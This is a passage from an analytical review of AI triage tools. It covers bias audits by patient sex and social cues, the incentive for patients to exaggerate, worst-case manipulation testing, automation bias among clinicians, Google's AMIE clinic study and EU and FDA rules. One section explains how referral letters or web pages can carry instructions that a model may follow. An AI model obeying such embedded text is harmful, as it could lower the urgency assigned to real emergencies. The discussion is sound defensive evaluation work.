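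These results are closer to earlier ones than Young and Matthews suggest. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to copy the triage decisions recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital, then swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 records. This changed 8.4% of the model's answers, with a net disadvantage for women of 1.1 points. In American records, 28.2% of answers changed, but the net disadvantage was only 2.2 points. Because the model learned from nurses' decisions, the disadvantage may partly reflect how those nurses triaged women, though Guerra-Adames and colleagues caution that they did not observe nurses at work.

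The bias also varies with complaint and age, which an average doesn't show. In chest pain, DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 pairs and to the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Across all complaints, Gemini showed no disadvantage for women under 45, but its ratio was 2.13 for patients 65 and over.

Telling the models to ignore demographic details did not work reliably. It brought Gemini's ratio down to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. The share of pairs given different triage levels roughly tripled for Mistral and nearly quadrupled for GPT-4.1 Nano. Nobody repeated identical cases under that prompt, so it is unclear whether those two models became more sensitive to sex or just more erratic.

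### When the answer should change

A changed answer is an error only if the altered detail is medically irrelevant. Sex is relevant when a 25-year-old has lower abdominal pain, for example, because a woman may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding. Age is relevant to even more complaints. If changing the patient's sex raises the chance of an emergency from 4% to 6%, above the 5% threshold for a cost ratio of 19:1, the two versions should get different advice.

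Young and Matthews left out pregnancies and 22 other cases tied to one sex, such as testicular complaints. They kept age the same in both versions of each case. This is sensible, but the remaining cases still include ordinary abdominal and chest pain, where sex can be informative.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that because both versions describe the same findings, their design deals with the objection that men who come to hospital may be sicker. This answers only part of the objection, since the same findings can indicate different risks in a man and a woman.

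In abdominal pain, DeepSeek gave women the less urgent level 2.4 times as often as men, the opposite of what the risk of an ectopic pregnancy would justify. Some of the skew in chest pain could reflect men's higher risk of a heart attack, but a ratio of nine to one is hard to defend on those grounds. Guerra-Adames and colleagues also found that retraining a model without any information about sex slightly improved its agreement with the nurses (weighted kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.63), so sex added little useful information, at least in those records.

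*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added demographic descriptions to medical questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. For one of the models, Google's MedGemma, 47 of the 68 changes that could be classified were towards more aggressive care. A safety test for triage should count unjustified increases and decreases in urgency separately, because missed emergencies do more harm than false alarms.

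Ideally, clinicians decide before the test which details are irrelevant to which complaints. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to call a change in the tool's answer biased or justified after seeing its direction.

### Social cues and stigmatising entries

Triage notes often contain social details whose relevance is less obvious. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added 32 such details, one at a time, to the records of 220 emergency visits. Each detail had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as private insurance and no insurance. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, assigned the ESI levels. For three-quarters of the details, the average level differed significantly between the two versions.

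Not all of these shifts are errors. The unfavourable versions included a discharge from hospital within the past two weeks, fear of a violent partner, and delaying care because of its cost. A triage nurse could reasonably take any of these into account. Three-quarters is therefore too high an estimate of the share of irrelevant cues that affect the model.

GPT-4o-mini rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of similar acuity, so a model that relies on this cue may favour White patients even if it does not use race.

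Some cues moved the level in the same direction in both versions, which suggests that just mentioning a topic can have an effect. Researchers can allow for this by adding a neutral sentence of similar length to the comparison case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one social phrase at a time but compares the result with a case that has no added phrase, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the detail from that of a longer text.

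In an npj Digital Medicine study, Philip Jarrett and colleagues judged the changes against what later happened to patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired emergency patients from two American hospitals who had been about equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which patient to see first. Given plain clinical information, they did well above chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

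The researchers then added details to the records and looked for harmful switches, in which a model's choice changed away from the patient who was going to get worse. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Results varied considerably between models.

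Stigmatising wording caused more harmful switches than neutral wording every time, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The comparison is useful because both versions add something to the record, but they don't always state the same facts. One neutral entry described opioid use disorder under treatment, while its stigmatising counterpart described heroin injected that day. The second patient has a higher risk of serious infection and overdose, so moving them down the queue is medically wrong as well as unfair.

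Adding race, language or insurance status did not consistently cause harmful switches, and the ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race or gender. Even with no effect on average, there could be effects in particular illnesses. According to Young and Matthews, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found preferences by sex and race only in some clinical situations.

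### Exaggerating to be seen sooner

Patients have a reason to exaggerate when a tool controls access to scarce care, for example by ranking a waiting room or releasing same-day appointments. A patient who learns which descriptions get priority can move ahead of people who describe their symptoms honestly. A chatbot that only gives advice doesn't create this incentive, because it can't move anyone up a queue.

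Suppose ten people are waiting for a doctor who spends ten minutes with each. An eleventh arrives, exaggerates and goes first. That patient saves 100 minutes, and each of the others waits ten minutes longer, so the total waiting time is the same. The harm is that people who may be sicker wait longer. Woodworth and Holmes found that delay raised the cost of care for the most acute patients but not for less urgent ones, which suggests that shifting the wait this way does more harm than good.

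Exaggeration can also make a true warning sign useless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have an emergency, and 16 of those 20 use a certain description. Another 64 people without an emergency sincerely use the same description.

| People who copy the description | Everyone who uses it | Share with an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20% |
| 160 | 240 | 6.7% |
| 320 | 400 | 4% |

Once 320 people have copied the description, the share falls below the 5% threshold for a 19:1 ratio. A tool that relied on the description alone should stop treating it as urgent, and the 16 patients with real emergencies would lose their priority. Appeals to honesty are unlikely to solve the problem, because each person who exaggerates has only a tiny effect on the share, and anyone who stays honest while others exaggerate falls further back in the queue.

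There is little direct evidence on how often patients exaggerate to triage tools, but emergency nursing offers some evidence of what happens when staff stop believing patients. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, a study of emergency staff in Jerusalem, a nurse compared psychiatric patients who visit often to the boy who cried wolf. The nurse said that staff push them aside and then discover that this time the illness is real. The staff were describing frequent visits and stigma, not proven exaggeration, but disbelief would be just as dangerous for a patient who had exaggerated in the past.

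Jarrett and colleagues' results are a strong argument against having the tool discount patients with many previous visits, because the frequent-visitor label already led models to pass over patients who were about to deteriorate. Checking a doubtful account is safer than discounting it. A hospital nurse can check within minutes, but a tool that patients use from home has fewer ways to do so. It is therefore better suited to deciding who gets a prompt call from a nurse than to assigning appointments.

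### Who else can alter the text

People other than the patient can also change what a tool reads. Relatives may type on the patient's behalf, and tools increasingly read referral letters, medical records and web pages, whose writers have different motives.

| Who alters the text | What they might gain | Who is likely to be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Faster care, or permission to avoid hospital | Others in the queue, or the patient |
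| Relative or carer | Faster care for the patient, or less cost and scrutiny | Others in the queue, or the patient |
| Author of a document or web page | Sales, influence or disruption | Potentially everyone whose case draws on it |

Altered text can mislead a tool by stating false facts or by influencing how the model carries out its task. The model can be influenced this way because it receives both its operator's instructions and the material it assesses as text, and it doesn't always distinguish them. It may therefore follow an odd instruction in a referral letter, whereas a nurse would ignore it and probably ask who wrote it.

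False medical facts and medically irrelevant text need different defences. If a healthy person copies a real patient's account of a heart attack exactly, the tool should send both people to hospital. No improvement in the model can help it tell identical texts apart, so the defence is to verify the facts. Text that adds no medical facts should never change the triage level, and a developer can fairly be held responsible if it does.

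Repairing the Kenyan chatbot that Mittal and colleagues tested cut its failures from seven in nine scenarios to none. But the simulated users were only playing down symptoms, as worried patients do. Someone deliberately looking for a weakness would adapt to the repair, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot could resist an attack.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A published success rate therefore means little unless the researchers state how many attempts they allowed.

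### From an average to a worst case

An ordinary safety test estimates the share of emergencies that a tool misses when patients describe them as they usually would. That share is a poor guide to manipulation, because a manipulator doesn't choose wording at random. A test for manipulation has to check whether any permitted alteration would make the tool miss the emergency.

For each emergency x, let A(x) be the set containing the original text and every permitted alteration of it, and let m be 1 if the tool misses the emergency and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

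Average miss rate = average of m(x) over all emergencies

Worst-case miss rate = average over all emergencies of the highest m found in A(x)

The worst-case rate is never lower than the average, and it can be far higher. Suppose a tool misses 4 of 100 emergencies in their original wording, and each of ten alterations causes it to miss three more. The miss rate under each alteration is 7%. The worst-case rate is also 7% if every alteration affects the same three patients, but it is 34% if each affects a different three. A report that listed the miss rate under each alteration separately would show 7% throughout in both cases.

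The stigma study has the same limitation. Its highest published rate for a single kind of detail is 9.5%, but if different details mislead a model about different patients, the share of patients who could be harmed by at least one detail would be higher.

A(x) should include only alterations that leave the correct triage level unchanged. If it included false claims that the symptoms had gone away, a tool could pass only by ignoring what patients wrote. The test for exaggeration instead measures how many minor cases an irrelevant alteration can cause the tool to rate as emergencies.

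A tool that randomly missed each emergency 4% of the time would have a 56% chance of missing it at least once in 20 identical runs. Testers should therefore run the unaltered text as often as the altered versions, or they will mistake an erratic tool for one that someone can manipulate.

### Whether to require worst-case safety

The main argument for a worst-case standard is that manipulation doesn't stay rare. A weakness that affects one patient in 10,000 by accident can affect many more once people know about it, and the same model may serve millions of users. A single altered document could also reach many patients at once. Another argument is that manipulation can harm people who didn't choose the risk, such as patients further back in the queue or those whose records a stranger has altered, unlike someone who misleads a tool about their own illness.

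However, a worst-case standard rewards excessive caution, since a tool that sends everyone to hospital would meet it. Testers also can't try every possible alteration, so a good result shows only that they didn't find a failure. Human triage doesn't meet this standard either. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that language models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the writing style changed. That is a reason to expect more of the models, but no nurse is required to be perfectly consistent. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also uses physicians as the benchmark when it removes gender or changes the tone of a case.

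A safeguard against manipulation can also do more harm to ordinary patients than it prevents. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users have an emergency. A safeguard reduces the miss rate for manipulated emergencies from 90% to 20%, leaves the miss rate for other emergencies unchanged, and causes 490 more needless referrals. If 1% of the emergencies involve manipulation, the safeguard prevents 1.4 misses and causes 350 needless referrals for each miss prevented. If one missed emergency is as bad as 99 needless referrals, the safeguard is worthwhile only if manipulation affects more than about 3.5% of emergencies.

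People often disagree about worst-case safety because they disagree about that percentage. Those who expect it to stay at 1% will reject the safeguard, while those who expect attackers to exploit any known weakness will accept it. Data from before the weakness became public can't show who is right.

Different kinds of text probably need different standards. For the patient's own account, developers can use average performance, with separate results for groups such as women with chest pain and frequent visitors, because patients seldom gain from making their own emergency look minor. For documents that other people can write or alter, a worst-case standard is easier to justify, at least for changes that would turn an emergency into a non-emergency. Developers can often meet that standard more easily by limiting what these documents can change. For example, a referral letter could raise the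 urgency level, but only a clinician could use it to lower the level. People could still exaggerate through a letter, so a hospital with a crowded waiting room would have to check those cases as well.

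## What happens when people act on the advice

A wrong triage level harms a patient only if someone acts on it and nobody corrects it in time. Most of the tests described so far evaluate only the tool's answer. The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the patient or nurse does next, how long treatment is delayed, and how much that delay matters for the illness.

### From a wrong level to a harmed patient

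Suppose 10,000 people consult a chatbot, 200 of them have an emergency, and it misses 10% of those emergencies. The rates in this example are invented.

| Step | Rate | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| The tool advises something less urgent than hospital | 10% of 200 | 20 |
| The patient follows the advice | 60% of 20 | 12 |
| Nobody corrects the mistake in time | two-thirds of 12 | 8 |
| The delay causes lasting harm | a quarter of 8 | 2 |

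The result is two harmed patients per 10,000 users. Each rate applies only to the patients who reached that step, and the steps are related. When an emergency feels mild, the tool is probably more likely to miss it, and the patient is probably more willing to stay at home. A survey of how often users in general follow advice could therefore underestimate the rate for the second step.

Halving any one of the four rates halves the harm. Phoning people a few hours after telling them to stay at home might therefore prevent as much harm as halving the miss rate, although the call would come too late to help many stroke patients.

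Correct advice can also fail because patients don't follow it. If 30% of the 180 patients whom the tool sends to hospital don't go, 54 people stay at home with an emergency, compared with 12 who stay because the tool told them to. Many of the 54 might have stayed at home without the tool, so the tool didn't necessarily cause their delay. But clearer or more persuasive advice could get some of them to hospital, and a test that scores only the triage level can't measure that improvement.

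### What patients do with the advice

There is little real data on how often people follow triage advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, includes an American study by Judson and colleagues of a COVID-19 self-triage tool. In that study, 53% of the people whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

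The 53% figure doesn't measure how many people ignore such advice. Some may have phoned a doctor who thought the visit unnecessary, and others may have felt better or gone to a hospital whose records the researchers couldn't see. The study also took place during a pandemic surge, when many people were avoiding hospitals. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a correctly referred patient will go to hospital.

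Judson and colleagues also used emergency visits as their reference standard. The tool had flagged 14 of the 16 people who went to an emergency department, a sensitivity of 87.5%. But a patient who has an emergency and follows wrong advice to stay at home makes no visit, so the study counts the advice as correct. The tool therefore looks safer when more patients follow its wrong advice.

In a Dutch study in the same review, 60% of the users an app overtriaged intended to follow its advice, but that was only about six people, and they may not have done so. A study by Cotte and colleagues looked at both intentions and the care people actually sought. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* that patients who used an AI symptom checker were less uncertain afterwards and made better use of care. The same benefit may be harder to get from a free-form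 conversation, since people using chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial chose the right action less than half the time.

The best studies would record what each person planned to do before consulting the tool, what they planned afterwards, and what they did. The first of these matters because wrong reassurance does the most harm to people who were about to leave for hospital. It does less harm to people who would have stayed at home anyway, though they miss the chance of being persuaded to go.

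### Four studies in primary care

Alamoudi and colleagues looked for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care, and only four qualified. Reported undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently:

| Study | What counted as undertriage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Any level less urgent than the nurse's | 151 of 877 patients (17.2%) |
| Netherlands | The app advised against calling a doctor and a telephone nurse advised calling | 14 of 126 patients (11%) |
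| Canada | A missed urgent case with potential for harm | 9 of 581 patients (2%) |
| United States | An emergency department visit that the tool had not advised | 2 of 16 visitors (12.5%) |

The American figure is a share of the people who went to an emergency department, while the other three are shares of everyone assessed. The definition used affects the figure even within one study. The Finnish researchers judged that 130 of their 151 undertriaged patients had still received safe advice, so they reported that 97.6% of assessments were safe. A nurse considered the remaining 21 patients urgent, but the tool did not classify them as urgent.

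None of the four studies reported a serious adverse event attributed to the tool. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the review's table of outcomes lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four. The Finnish researchers did examine their 21 most serious disagreements individually and found that none had compromised a patient's safety.

Many of the patients were also in little danger from wrong advice, because they had already come in for care. The Finnish patients had walked into a health centre and the Canadian patients used a tablet in a waiting room, so clinicians assessed them whatever the tool advised.

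Even careful follow-up would probably have found no harmed patients, because the three studies that the reviewers pooled had 1,303 patients between them. If a tool harmed two users in 10,000, as in the invented example, there would be a 77% chance that no one in a group of that size was harmed. Researchers would have to follow about 15,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmed patient.

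The pooled estimate, that triage was safe in 90.8% of assessments, adds little because its 95% confidence interval runs from 31.9% to 99.5%. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and the reviewers, who searched for studies up to November 2025, found no prospective evaluation of a language model that met their criteria. The range from 2% to 17.2% is therefore not an estimate for chatbots. None of the four studies compared safety between groups of patients, although two had collected enough data to do so.

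### Doctors who see wrong advice

Developers of clinician-facing tools often rely on a nurse or doctor to catch the tool's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in a randomised trial in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

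Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, its leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. The doctors could also ignore the tool. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

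The trial doesn't show that doctors would have done better without the tool, because every doctor had access to it. It also tested an older model, on diagnosis rather than triage. But conditions in the trial were in some ways easier than at a triage desk, where a nurse has a queue and far less than 12 minutes per patient. Liu and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to doubt that clinicians' oversight can make up for a model's faults.

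*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of decisions. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

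Physicians were much more likely to follow wrong advice when a cited source seemed to support it. In cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no cited source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the researchers didn't assign sources at random, harder questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, hospitals shouldn't assume that adding citations to a triage recommendation makes errors easier to catch. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not undo the harm of biased AI recommendations.

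### Whether a human check makes undertriage acceptable

The argument for tolerating more misses from a clinician-facing tool is that the clinician and the tool will rarely miss the same emergencies. A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on how they work together.

Take 1,000 emergencies and a tool that misses 10% of them. Suppose a nurse working alone would miss 34%, about the share of patients needing critical interventions whom the nurses in Sax and colleagues' study placed below level 2. Assume that the nurse's errors are unrelated to the tool's. Chanda and colleagues' physicians switched to the model's correct answer about 65% of the time when they were wrong, and kept their own correct answer about 65% of the time when the model was wrong. If the nurse behaves the same way, the results are:

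| Who decides | Emergencies missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 340 |
| Nurse, after seeing the tool's level | 164 |
| Tool alone | 100 |
| Nurse records a level first, and the more urgent of the two levels stands | 34 |

The nurse does much better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone. Of the 164 missed emergencies, the tool recognised 107 that the nurse then downgraded, and the nurse would have caught 23 without the tool.

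This fits the trials that *AI Consilium* summarises. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed written cases better than physicians without it, but not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

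The last policy in the table misses the fewest emergencies because it misses one only when the nurse and the tool both do. It also produces more false alarms. If the nurse and the tool would each wrongly flag 20% of the patients without an emergency, and their errors are unrelated, together they would flag 36%. The figure of 34 missed emergencies is optimistic, because a patient who looks well to the nurse may also seem well in the notes the tool reads. If the nurse also missed every emergency that the tool missed, the policy would miss 100, as many as the tool alone.

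A nurse's check can justify a higher miss rate for the tool, but only if the hospital measures how many emergencies the nurse and tool together miss, rather than assuming that a clinician's final decision will catch the tool's mistakes. This justification doesn't apply to a patient-facing tool, because only the patient checks its advice.

### Google's study in a Boston clinic

Google ran a closely watched test of a language model with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) described the study in detail in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) later announced its publication in October.

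A chatbot called AMIE interviewed 100 adults up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic, then suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and had to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, if the chatbot distressed the patient, if its advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The analysis included the 98 patients who went on to see their clinician.

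The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they did step in to speak to three patients. They checked one for a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and clarified for another when to seek emergency care. With the third, they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

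There were no stops in 98 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). The limit is higher for each version of the chatbot alone. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because of delays, and with no stops in 50 conversations, the upper limit is almost 6%.

These limits apply only to stops. The study gives no upper limit on the share of emergencies that AMIE would miss, because clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and nobody in the study was sent for it afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to direct unstable patients to emergency care "remains unstudied" in real practice.

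The study also left out pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Older people are more likely to have the atypical illnesses that are hardest to triage. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

The AMIE study does offer good evidence on other questions. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 88 of 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. The study also showed that a planned check can fail for ordinary reasons. Clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it.

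Other prospective work also covers tasks close to triage rather than triage itself. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study in which patients who talked to a language model before seeing a specialist had more efficient consultations. They also describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, which may be quick enough for a patient with a rash but not for one with anaphylaxis.

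### Testing in stages

A hospital can limit the harm from an unsafe tool by giving it more influence in stages, and only as the evidence improves. Each stage can reveal faults that the earlier ones can't.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Wrong levels, including in rare illnesses and particular groups of patients | What the tool would have asked, or how people would respond |
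| Silent running beside staff | Errors on current patients, missing data, software failures | Whether the advice changes anyone's decision |
| Supervised use | How people use the tool, and what supervisors have to correct | Rare harm, or what happens without a supervisor |
| Randomised trial | Whether emergencies get treatment sooner or later than under usual care | Very rare harm, or the safety of later versions |
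| Monitoring | Rare harm, and changes after an update | What would have happened without the tool |

The test by Nedos and colleagues on 39,375 Greek emergency visits belongs to the first stage. In silent running, the tool receives the same information as the nurse in real time, but nobody sees its answer. This reveals problems that don't show up in tidy records, such as a blood pressure reading that arrives ten minutes after the triage decision. A patient-facing tool can't run unnoticed because patients have to talk to it, but they can answer its questions in the waiting room, and a nurse can then triage them without seeing the result.

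Google's study is an example of supervised use. The team paused recruiting after the first ten patients until staff had read all the transcripts. Alamoudi and colleagues cite DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting this kind of early clinical evaluation.

A trial is the first stage that can show whether patients are better off, but deaths and lasting injuries are usually too rare to be its main outcome. If two in 10,000 people died or had a lasting injury under usual care, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a tool had halved the rate. A more practical measure is the time from first contact to treatment among patients who turn out to have an emergency. Researchers have to use hospital and death records to find those patients in both groups, including the ones who stayed at home.

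An update can make the earlier results obsolete. Before switching, a hospital can rerun a fixed set of emergency cases and run the new version alongside the old one without showing users its advice. After the switch, the quickest warning sign is a change in the share of users the tool sends to hospital. If that share fell from 10% to 8%, data from about 3,200 users before the update and 3,200 after it would probably be enough to detect the change, and the hospital wouldn't need to follow anyone up. It would then have to check whether the tool was now failing to refer emergencies.

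### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. Providers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy, monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents. They must also design the systems so that a person can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Qazi and colleagues' result suggests that awareness alone won't be enough, since the doctors in their study had been trained to evaluate AI output.

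These obligations were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Separate EU rules for medical devices already cover software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and they are stricter if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration in health.

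In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for medical use as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In its guidance, the FDA treats time-critical decisions as a poor fit for this exemption because the clinician may not have time for that review. A tool that flags patients who need immediate treatment may therefore need FDA authorisation.

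The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, but the FDA still doesn't examine every symptom checker. Under its 2022 policy on device software, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for some lower-risk functions, including questionnaires about symptoms that recommend a suitable type of healthcare facility, which is essentially home triage. It is unclear how far that policy extends to a language model that answers freely. A company can also argue that a general chatbot isn't a medical device, and OpenAI describes its health product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People with no clinician to correct a mistake may therefore be using the tools that regulators examine least.

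A manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future updates and how it will test them, and updates within an authorised plan need no new application. For a triage tool, such a plan could require the manufacturer to show that each new model misses no more emergencies than the last.

England may introduce AI triage before anyone has published this kind of evidence. Alamoudi and colleagues note that a national rollout through the NHS App was announced before any published prospective evaluation of its safety or fairness. The target date is April 2028, which leaves time to run the system silently and under supervision first.
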